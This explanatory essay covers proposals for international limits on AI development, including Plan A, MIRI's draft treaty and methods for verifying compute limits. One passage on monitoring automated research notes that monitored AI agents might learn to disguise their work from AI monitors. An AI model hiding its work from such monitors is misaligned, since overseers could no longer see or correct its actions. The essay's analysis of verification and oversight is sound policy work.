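On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that he would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, lists four "guardrails":

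- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about what they know and quick to report incidents, so that governments and the public learn of the risks.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept away from bad actors.

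Burnham's reason for urgency is recursive self-improvement. After talking to AISI and the heads of AI companies, he warned that AI development might soon involve "little or no human at all". He could also point to a recent attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. Its speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI tools. AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December, and Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries.

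The compact has no treaty text yet, so we can only partly guess what it would require of states. The guardrails on disclosure and independent checks would probably need national laws much like those of California and Illinois. None of the four guardrails directly limits the pace of development, which is odd given that Burnham's warning is largely about pace.

The guardrail on control could be much stricter than it looks. AISI told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). If countries took the promise of control literally, a developer without such proof could not train a more powerful model, though countries would more likely treat the promise as an aim.

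Britain has not yet imposed these duties at home, so Burnham will be asking other countries to accept rules that Britain has not tried. The government wants international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). Waiting makes some sense for a country that hosts few frontier developers. The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require reports of serious attacks within 24 hours, but it is aimed at essential services and the firms that run their computers, which are more likely to be attacked by a rogue agent than to have made it.

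The G20 works by consensus, so one unwilling member can keep substantive commitments out of a text. Its last agreement on AI, reached under the American presidency, was *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), which opens with productivity, industrial growth and help for small businesses. Burnham does have potential allies, such as India's prime minister, Narendra Modi. Outlook India reported in *Modi Calls For Global AI Compact And Human-Centred Tech At G20* that he has called at the G20 for a global compact based on human oversight, safety by design and transparency.

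### The United Nations and the testing institutes

The United Nations has the widest membership of any forum but the least power over developers. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel reviews existing research on the opportunities and risks of non-military AI, and its reports are not allowed to prescribe policy. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. It scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

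These bodies cannot inspect a company or tell a government what to do. The closest precedent is the UN's climate panel, whose reports gave negotiators a shared account of the science but did not settle what each country should do. A similar account would help with AI, because governments still disagree about whether the danger is real. But an annual report would struggle to keep up, since in 2026 the best model's result on AISI's attack tests was out of date within months.

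Testing institutes work faster. Ten of them, including those of Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan and Kenya, formed an international network in November 2024 to compare methods and run joint tests. China is not a member. In late 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Two members, Britain's AISI and the US institute CAISI, worked together on Kimi K3 in July 2026, but by September the White House was asking developers to hold new models back from AISI. Common standards are harder to apply when one member can delay another's access to models.

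### AI 2040: Plan A

The most detailed proposal for pacing AI by international agreement is *AI 2040: Plan A*, published on July 9, 2026 by the AI Futures Project, which also suggested computing quotas for American companies. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) announced it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, shortly before AI systems would have taken over AI research, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

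The deal works in stages:

1. Every country declares its AI data centers, and all training of new models stops. Existing models go on serving customers.
2. After long negotiations, training resumes under "total research transparency". Companies publish their model designs, training methods and safety techniques. Customers' conversations stay private, and so do the weights, because a secret project could build on them and anyone could strip out their safeguards.
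3. Companies in other countries catch up, since nobody can hoard better methods.
4. In the mid-2030s, countries hold AI at about the level of the best human experts and use it for research on alignment. They can extend this pause indefinitely if the problem remains unsolved.

Under the plan, each government supervises its own companies and can see what the others are doing, but there is no world regulator. If one country thinks another's research is dangerous, it raises the matter and the two may agree on a ban.

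80,000 Hours' interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, describes a slowdown in which the economy still grows about 85% a year by 2032–33. By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans have paid work, and the rest live on a "citizens' dividend".

Kokotajlo and his colleagues considered a complete and lasting halt, which they call Plan S. They rejected it mainly because treaties end, as the START nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow did after about thirty years. A long halt would also give a secret project more time to succeed. They say people should prefer Plan S if they expect the deal to be stable and doubt that more capable models would help with safety research.

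One danger of Plan A is that the world would keep building data centers during the deal, so a race that restarted afterward would go far faster than the one the deal had stopped. If the stock of AI chips doubled every year, it would grow 128-fold in seven years. The plan therefore proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", under which each side could make sure the other's new data centers did not survive the end of the deal. In the scenario, China builds its new centers in Canada and the United States builds its new centers in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, American and Canadian forces would try to seize the Chinese centers, and China would destroy its machines before they could be captured.

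The hardest part to believe is that a government would destroy very expensive equipment in the middle of a crisis, when it would have every reason to delay in the hope of saving the deal. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, concedes that expanding data centers is a good idea only if secret projects are a serious concern and both the inspections and the destruction can be relied on, according to *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*, an unofficial guide. If any of these conditions failed, Plan S would look better.

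Plan A also assumes that the United States acts wisely. It predicts strong opposition from the leading AI companies, which would have to give away their methods. Semafor reported that people who want AI to advance quickly reject the premise that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity. Kokotajlo's group estimates a 5–20% chance that something like Plan A will happen, and he thinks the risk of total catastrophe would still be roughly 15% if it did. He defends the plan as better than the alternatives he knows.

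The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, would go further. Under its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the size of training runs and ban research that leads toward superintelligence, potentially for decades. A joint technical body would monitor AI chips. MIRI lists drawbacks including lost benefits, leaks of sensitive information through inspection, some risk of authoritarian abuse and the end of America's technological lead. It doesn't expect governments to adopt the treaty soon, and offers it as an end goal that they could approach in stages.

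### What do China, the United States and Europe want?

Chinese officials responded within days to the September calls for a slowdown. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. He called for "open and inclusive development of AI for good and for all" (Xinhua, 2026, *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance*). The commerce ministry was harsher, calling Amodei's essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

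An editorial in the state-run newspaper Global Times made the best-known charge, that the essay was a "Cold War playbook" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). Some Western reports attributed the phrase to Beijing, but the ministries did not use it. This matters when judging whether China would negotiate, because a government can disown an editorial more easily than its own statement.

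Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained in the Global Times that Amodei asked China to cooperate while asking Washington to keep advanced chips from it. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute raised the same problem, asking, if the United States restricts China's computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" Amodei could reply that arms control has often gone together with trade restrictions. But a country that signs a limit while its rival controls its supply of chips may suspect that the rival wants to keep it behind permanently.

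China has its own proposals. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China offered to host in Shanghai. Xi has promoted open-source AI and a governance framework centered on developing countries. These plans focus on sharing the technology and giving poorer countries a voice, and would not obviously restrain a Chinese developer. But at the September summit Xi called for AI to remain "under human control" (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). That is close to the central principle of Burnham's compact, so China might be able to sign it.

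The American administration prefers to act at home and opposes global rules. At the UN Security Council in September 2025, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". A year later, President Trump answered calls for a slowdown by saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". At the time of Xi's visit, he said he would leave regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is". The warning channel fits this position because it puts no duty on American companies. A pacing agreement or a Manchester Compact with binding inspections would not fit it.

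The European Union has put most of its effort into its own law, the AI Act, though European governments also voted for the UN's scientific panel. Since August 2026 the act has allowed the European Commission to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It applies to any company that offers its models in Europe, so it can shape American and Chinese products without a treaty. But the act regulates the risks of particular models and does not limit how fast capabilities grow, so the EU would still need an international agreement or a new law to control the pace of development.

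### Would limits hand the lead to China?

Trump objects that a slowdown would let China catch up, and many people at American AI companies share this fear, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). This objection applies most clearly if the United States slows down alone. A joint limit would hold back both countries, and the concern would then be that one of them might cheat.

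Kokotajlo now recommends that the United States regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that slower American progress would leave Chinese developers less to copy or steal, as his colleagues did when they proposed computing quotas.

A simple model with invented numbers helps to test this. Measure capability in points, and suppose American developers gain 10 points a year. Chinese developers gain 6 points a year by their own efforts, plus 0.8 points for every point by which they trail, because a bigger gap leaves more to copy:

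China's speed = 6 + 0.8 × the American lead.

With a lead of 5 points, China's speed is 6 + 4 = 10, so both countries advance at the same speed and the lead stays at six months. The table shows what happens if only the United States slows down.

| American speed | China's eventual speed | Eventual American lead |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points a year | 10 | 5 points, or 6 months |
| 8 points a year | 8 | 2.5 points, or just under 4 months |
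| 5 points a year | 6 | None: China draws level after about two years and moves ahead |

Kokotajlo is right that if the US slows down, China does too, though the US lead still shrinks, as Trump rightly says. A modest slowdown gives safety researchers more time and preserves some of that lead, but a severe one ends it, and China then determines how fast frontier AI advances.

The answer depends on how fast China could advance by itself, which nobody outside its laboratories knows. In September the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distill American models. China's commerce ministry called the claim groundless and said many AI companies use distillation. If the agencies are right about the scale of the copying, a US slowdown would also slow China substantially. Some of the best evidence for Kokotajlo's reply therefore comes from the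 people most worried about theft. Slowing down alone would be riskier if China's denial is true.

In the model, chip controls would slow China's own progress, and better security would reduce what it can copy. Both make it safer for the United States to slow down first, which is why Amodei paired them with pacing. China, however, calls these measures containment. A US administration could offer to relax them in return for a verified limit, but it would then lose their protection if China broke the deal.

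Timing complicates Kokotajlo's advice. Plan A assumes that the United States will still have a large lead in 2029, which would give China a strong reason to fear an unlimited race and sign an agreement. If the United States slowed down first, it would lose some of that lead before negotiations began. A short domestic slowdown with a clear offer to China would lose less of it than an open-ended one. John Strand, who owns a security firm, told TechRadar that limits will be hard to maintain until both countries and the main developers join the same talks.

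### Who would set the terms?

Most of the world would have little say in these agreements. The warning channel has two members, and most countries do not belong to the G20. Before announcing his plan, Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He had good reason to ask what they were seeing in their own research, but the main evidence for a rule should not come from the firms it will bind.

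The US order in June that cut off foreign users of Claude Fable 5 showed other countries that they could lose access to AI models they depend on. In *Andy Burnham's AI Question*, Manthorpe describes "a major panic" among AI thinkers outside the United States. A treaty that gave the United States and China joint control over frontier models could make such a cutoff harder to escape, because a hospital in Brazil, for example, could no longer switch to a Chinese model if it lost an American one.

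The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a precedent. It let five countries keep nuclear weapons and asked everyone else to do without them. It has probably helped limit the number of nuclear states, but many of the others still complain that the five have not disarmed as they promised. Plan A tries to avoid a similar split by letting companies everywhere catch up. Even so, the United States and China would write the rules, and Canada and Mongolia would host data centers that their neighbors might one day storm. The plan offers the hosts money, jobs and a share of the new AI economy.

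A deal between two countries is easier to reach than one among nearly two hundred, which matters a lot if the danger is a few years away. The two countries could start alone and still accept obligations to all the others, such as not cutting off civilian users abroad without a stated reason and warning any affected country of serious incidents. The US–China channel, as the two governments have described it, would not have required anyone to tell Australia about the Medicare breach sooner than OpenAI did.

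## How could compliance with an international limit be checked?

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI training, each would fear that the other was secretly breaking the agreement. Each would want to check the other's data centers, but neither would want to reveal its own models, code or military work. Researchers call this the problem of verification. Most of their proposals start from AI chips, because few factories can make them and they are harder to copy or hide than code and data.

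### What would an inspector need to establish?

Governments would first declare their large stocks of AI chips and what the chips were doing. Declarations alone would not be enough, since self-reporting does not replace outside checks, as the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) puts it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the inspector's job into four parts:

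- finding any large stock of chips that the declaration leaves out;
- making sure that the declared chips are not also doing undeclared work;
- confirming that each declared training run is the real one;
- testing whether that run and the resulting model obey the rules.

Suppose a country declares 100,000 chips and says they are used only to answer customers' requests. It could be hiding another 30,000 chips in a warehouse, training a model on the declared chips at night, or keeping false records of what the chips do. Missing any one of these would let the country cheat, so the verification system is about as reliable as its weakest part.

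### Why is a large training run visible?

A frontier training run needs a lot of equipment in use for a long time. The Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations a second. Chips spend part of a run waiting for data, so assume that 40% of this capacity does useful work. In one day, a chip then performs

10^15 × 0.40 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10^19 operations.

At that rate, 10^26 operations take about 2.9 million chip-days, or about 29,000 chips running for 100 days. The chips, cooling and other equipment would draw roughly 29 megawatts (MW), enough for more than 20,000 American homes. Somebody has to buy the chips, house them and connect them with fast cables, and each step leaves evidence.

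Several trends make training runs harder to detect. Better algorithms achieve the same capability with fewer operations, newer chips each perform more operations per second, and developers can split a run between sites. The table applies these changes one after another, using invented figures.

| Hypothetical change | Chips needed for the same result in 100 days |
|---|---|
| None | 29,000 |
| Methods become three times as efficient | 9,600 |
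| Chips also become five times as fast | 1,900 |
| The developer also splits the work between four sites | 480 at each site |

Newer chips use more electricity each, so switching to them reduces power use less than it reduces the number of chips. Someone evading the limit could also use a tenth of the chips for ten times as long.

A limit on the main training run would also miss some gains in capability, such as those from the later training that OpenAI used to make its research model more persistent. A developer can also get better results from a finished model by letting it reason for longer or running many copies together, which involves no training for an inspector to find.

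The lower the limit, the smaller the training runs that inspectors must be able to detect. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set a ceiling on training, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. In the example above, a run at the highest ceiling would take 290,000 chips, which would be very hard to hide, while a run at the lowest would take 290. The lowest ceiling comes from MIRI's draft treaty, which also sets a separate limit on later training and would require monitoring of any group of chips equivalent to 16 H100s.

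### How do the methods compare?

| Method | What it can detect | What a rival learns | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and location checks | Chips that have moved or disappeared | Who owns the chips and roughly where they are | About a year for a first version |
| Satellites and power records | Large undeclared data centers | The size of buildings and their electricity use | Available now |
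| Records kept by chips | Work that differs from what the owner declared | Little, if the security holds | Basic features exist, but secure versions need years |
| Records kept by network equipment | Work that differs from what the owner declared | Little, if both sides trust the devices | Early pilots |
| Re-running samples of declared work | False records of a training run | Code, data and weights, unless a jointly secured center does the work | Needs trusted computers that do not yet exist |
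| On-site inspectors | Missing or altered chips, hidden rooms | The layout and security of the site | Available now |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any violation that enough people know about | Whatever the staff disclose | Available now, but reliability is uncertain |

### Finding the chips

A registry would list each chip's serial number, owner and location. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, looked for checks that the United States could introduce within about a year to enforce its export rules, and that could later support an international agreement. In one such check, an official picks serial numbers at random and gives the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or trade office. Chips that had gone to another country would probably arrive late or not at all. The burden on an honest owner is modest, because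 data centers already replace faulty chips.

A chip can also help prove its location. A trusted server sends it a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sent its message, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometers. Nvidia is developing software that works this way. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost less than $1 million and the servers $2.5–12.5 million a year. The Chip Security Act, which a House committee passed unanimously in March 2026, would require location checks on advanced chips that American companies export.

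The method cannot locate chips that are still in a warehouse. A cheater who extracted a chip's key could also answer from somewhere else, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) warns that current chips are not designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting the key.

New chips are easier to track than old ones. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need, so a registry could begin at the factory. Of 20.2 million AI chips already produced, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that on the order of a million chips would still be unaccounted for after further work. That is more than 30 times as many as the 10^26 run needs, although they probably have many different owners.

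Satellites can help find the rest without the other country's permission. They reliably spot data centers above about 10 MW, enough for 10,000 H100s, because these sites usually have cooling towers that look out of place on a fairly small building. At a tenth of that size, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and a center with 100 chips fits in a shipping container. The 10 MW threshold comes mainly from one study, whose software found every site above that size in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better.

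Power companies' records have similar limits. A constant load of 10 megawatts stands out, but aluminum smelters and cryptocurrency mines also draw that much, and millions of ordinary businesses have loads of around 100 kilowatts. Deliberate concealment makes detection harder. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could fully rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

### Checking what the chips do

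The same chips can train a model or answer customers' questions, so an inspector who finds them must still learn how their owner uses them. Some chips have a feature called confidential computing, which lets two parties run a program they have both approved without either seeing the other's data. A chip could use this feature to sign a record of which model it ran and on what data. In principle, this method gives the most exact evidence with the least loss of secrecy.

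The weakness is chip security. Baker and colleagues cite 55 vulnerabilities that researchers found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's versions of this kind of technology. Owners often cannot repair such flaws after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Governments might also fear that a rival could use the monitoring features to switch off their chips. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

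Separate devices avoid some of these problems. A network tap copies a sample of the data passing between machines, which an inspector can compare with the declared work. To protect secrets, the device can keep only a short code calculated from the data. Without revealing the data, the code lets the inspector check later whether the owner has handed over the original or a substitute. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a "Secure Gateway Device" for recording traffic in a way both sides can trust.

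Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think that with focused work, some monitoring devices might be ready and in place within several months. Baker and colleagues are more cautious about how soon taps could capture all the traffic between individual chips, because manufacturers would have to redesign the surrounding hardware. Taps between whole servers are simpler but capture less of the traffic, so the quickest devices to install would also make cheating easier.

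Work on prototypes has begun. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the engineering firm amodo, describes the firm's own pilot on a rack of Nvidia chips and another by the startup Lucid Computing. A government-funded team attacks Lucid's system and publishes the results, including failures. Both companies have an interest in promoting these tools, so the attackers' published results will be more useful than the companies' own assessments.

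Limiting the connections between groups of chips could be simpler than recording everything the chips do. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow one to the outside. The slow connection would still carry answers to customers, which are short pieces of text, but large training runs need groups to exchange far more data. As an invented example, suppose the groups must exchange 2 trillion bytes after each training step and the link carries 10 million bytes a second. One exchange would take about 55 hours, and a run can need tens of thousands of steps. Limiting connections needs little new technology and reveals no code, but training methods that exchange data less often would make it less effective.

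An inspector can check a declared training run by repeating parts of it. The developer saves copies of the model at regular intervals during training. The inspector picks intervals at random, repeats the training in each from the saved copy at its start, using the declared code and data, and checks whether the result closely matches the next saved copy. If a developer had falsified 5% of the intervals, an inspector who repeated 60 would have a 95% chance of finding at least one false interval (1 − 0.95^60). If it had falsified only 1%, the chance would be 45%. A developer might also invent saved copies that pass the test, so researchers are working on further checks.

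Repeating a developer's work to check it exposes the developer's most valuable secrets. Harack and colleagues therefore propose a neutral data center that both sides would build and guard together. It would run the tests, release little more than the result, and prevent either side from taking the data out. Both sides would still have to trust a large amount of complex hardware.

Even a perfect match would not show that the chips had done nothing else. Inspectors would also need to account for the rest of the chips' time, perhaps by using power meters to estimate how hard they are working. In a data center with 300,000 chips, even a 10% error in that estimate could let the owner secretly use 30,000 of them, enough for the 10^26 run in 100 days.

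### Inspectors and insiders

Human inspectors could start soonest. They can count chips, look for tampering, install cameras and check a building's design for hidden rooms. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates this method "currently deployable", but inspections take a lot of labor, and inspectors cannot watch a site continuously or tell what software is running by looking at a rack of servers.

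A determined owner can also deceive inspectors. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors accused three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme put non-working replicas, with the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers, in place of servers that had already left. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking people's credentials and whether the machines work. Video inspections are cheaper, but a cheater could substitute AI-generated footage, so inspectors would need to ask for unexpected actions during the call.

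Whistleblowers can reveal things that no instrument measures, such as a secret site or a false set of records. Many people can work on a single AI model. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini listed 1,254. For illustration, suppose 200 people know about a violation and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a year. The chance of at least one report that year is about 87%. With 20 people, it is about 18%. A government that watches its staff and threatens their families could make reporting much less likely. Rewards and asylum for whistleblowers and their families could make it more likely.

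### What carries over from nuclear inspection?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) counts declared nuclear material, inspects sites, monitors them with cameras and takes samples that can reveal undeclared work. Much of this has an equivalent for AI. Inspectors can count chips, which are scarce and hard to make, like enriched uranium. Rivals have also agreed to disclose sensitive locations before, as when the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were.

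The IAEA's worst failure was missing Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program in the late 1980s, when its inspectors concentrated on declared sites. The agency then began to consider a wider range of information about each country. An AI agreement would repeat the mistake if it monitored declared data centers well but did little to look for hidden ones.

Other parts of the nuclear approach work less well for AI. An inventory check can detect missing uranium but not a copied AI model, because copying leaves the original in place. Copies also emit no radiation. Better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given ability, whereas the amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not shrink every year.

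Civilian use also makes AI chips harder to control than uranium. Ordinary reactor fuel must be enriched further, with special equipment, before it can be used in a uranium bomb, whereas a data center that serves hospitals and banks can start training a model by changing its software. Banning the chips would therefore harm civilian users far more than banning weapons-grade uranium does. If the chips stayed legal, inspectors would have to check how people use millions of them.

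Politics can also stop inspectors from using their legal powers. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows inspections at short notice anywhere in a member country, with no right of refusal, but no member has ever asked for one. AMC (2026), a proposal from an arms-control center at Uppsala University, argues that governments avoid accusing countries with powerful allies. It suggests that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically. No government would then have to make an accusation, but a powerful country could still refuse to let inspectors in.

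*Who Watches*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, examines several arms-control agreements and recommends that governments start by overseeing AI laboratories directly while preparing an international body. This approach suits a limit between the United States and China, which could begin before other countries agree on who should employ the inspectors.

### Why is automated AI research harder to check?

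A limit on research would be harder to check than a limit on training because it has to cover many small activities instead of one large one. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the improvements in methods behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had come up with about half of these improvements using less computing power than eight H100s provide, or roughly 10^21 operations in total. At the rate used above, eight chips would finish that many operations in less than four days. That total is 100,000 times smaller than a 10^26 run, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

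Research becomes easier to detect at the stage that matters most, when a team tests its ideas at scale. Any team that wants to advance the frontier eventually has to do this, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. But by then a secret project may have gathered a long list of promising ideas.

Automating AI research removes much of the other evidence. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people could contribute to frontier AI, few enough for governments to track. Automated researchers are programs that anyone with the weights can copy, and they don't change jobs, attend conferences or report their employer. A secret project that needed only a few trusted people would have few potential whistleblowers.

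Recognizing forbidden research may be the hardest part of checking compliance. When an AI agent does research, its chips mostly generate text and code, as they do for ordinary customers. An inspector who could perfectly separate training from other uses would still miss an agent designing a better training method. Someone would have to read what the agent wrote and decide whether faster software was a normal product improvement or forbidden research. METR had trouble interpreting some of the evidence about automated research at Anthropic even though the company had invited it in, and a hostile government would reveal less.

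Scher lists 28 measures that could help. For known developers, the most promising are AI systems that read the developer's code and its agents' work and alert a person only when they find a likely violation. This would protect most secrets, but the monitored agents might learn to disguise their work. Inspectors could also look for the results of secret research. If a developer uses an unknown training method on a large, monitored group of chips, inspectors can ask where the method came from. The developer could avoid the question only by training on hidden chips, so this check depends on finding most of the large chip sites.

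A government could also abuse its powers to monitor research by spying on scientists or suppressing work it disliked. Watching AI agents closely raises fewer objections than watching people, which is one reason to focus on the agents.

These difficulties affect the pacing proposals. Auditors would have to recognize automated AI research to enforce either a rule that only older models may do it or a ban on fully automating it. A limit on the computing power used for training is easier to check, but it doesn't address all of its supporters' concerns.

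### What is feasible now?

Harack and colleagues judge that countries could not yet verify compliance with rules about what data centers compute, but could do so after about five years of serious effort. They think this holds even if developers can split training between sites and algorithms improve quickly. Scher and Thiergart similarly think inspections could begin at once, but most technical methods need years of research. Baker and colleagues expect methods that rely on people to be ready first, and think the technical ones will be easy to evade until research has progressed.

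If governments needed strong assurance sooner, they could switch off their chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm it, which *The Closing Window* (2026) describes as a last resort. Inspectors could check this much more easily than they could check software, but the chips could no longer serve customers. The first stage of *AI 2040: Plan A* is more ambitious because it stops training but keeps existing models running. Rivals would need a reliable way to tell whether each other's chips were training models or running them.

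If serious work on the tools started in January 2027 and took five years, they would be ready in 2032, three years after the scenario's deal between the United States and China. AI agents may speed up the engineering, but they will also help people attack the monitoring devices. Designers should therefore assume that a cheating government will be able to hack at least as well as GPT-6.2 Astra.

American and Chinese researchers have begun to work on the problem together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026) discusses how the two countries could turn broad safety goals into claims that each could check. It notes that verification methods vary in maturity and calls for more research and testing.

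An early agreement would therefore have to be fairly crude. It could require countries to register new chips, admit inspectors to the largest data centers and protect whistleblowers. The limit could be set high enough that breaking it would take tens of thousands of chips. Those checks would make a large secret training run slower, more expensive and riskier, but they would not rule out a smaller one. Baker and colleagues doubt that any system could prevent countries from reaching a given level of capability forever, because the computation needed to reach it keeps falling. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced models while people prepare defenses, and suggest limits on chip production as a costly way to gain more time.
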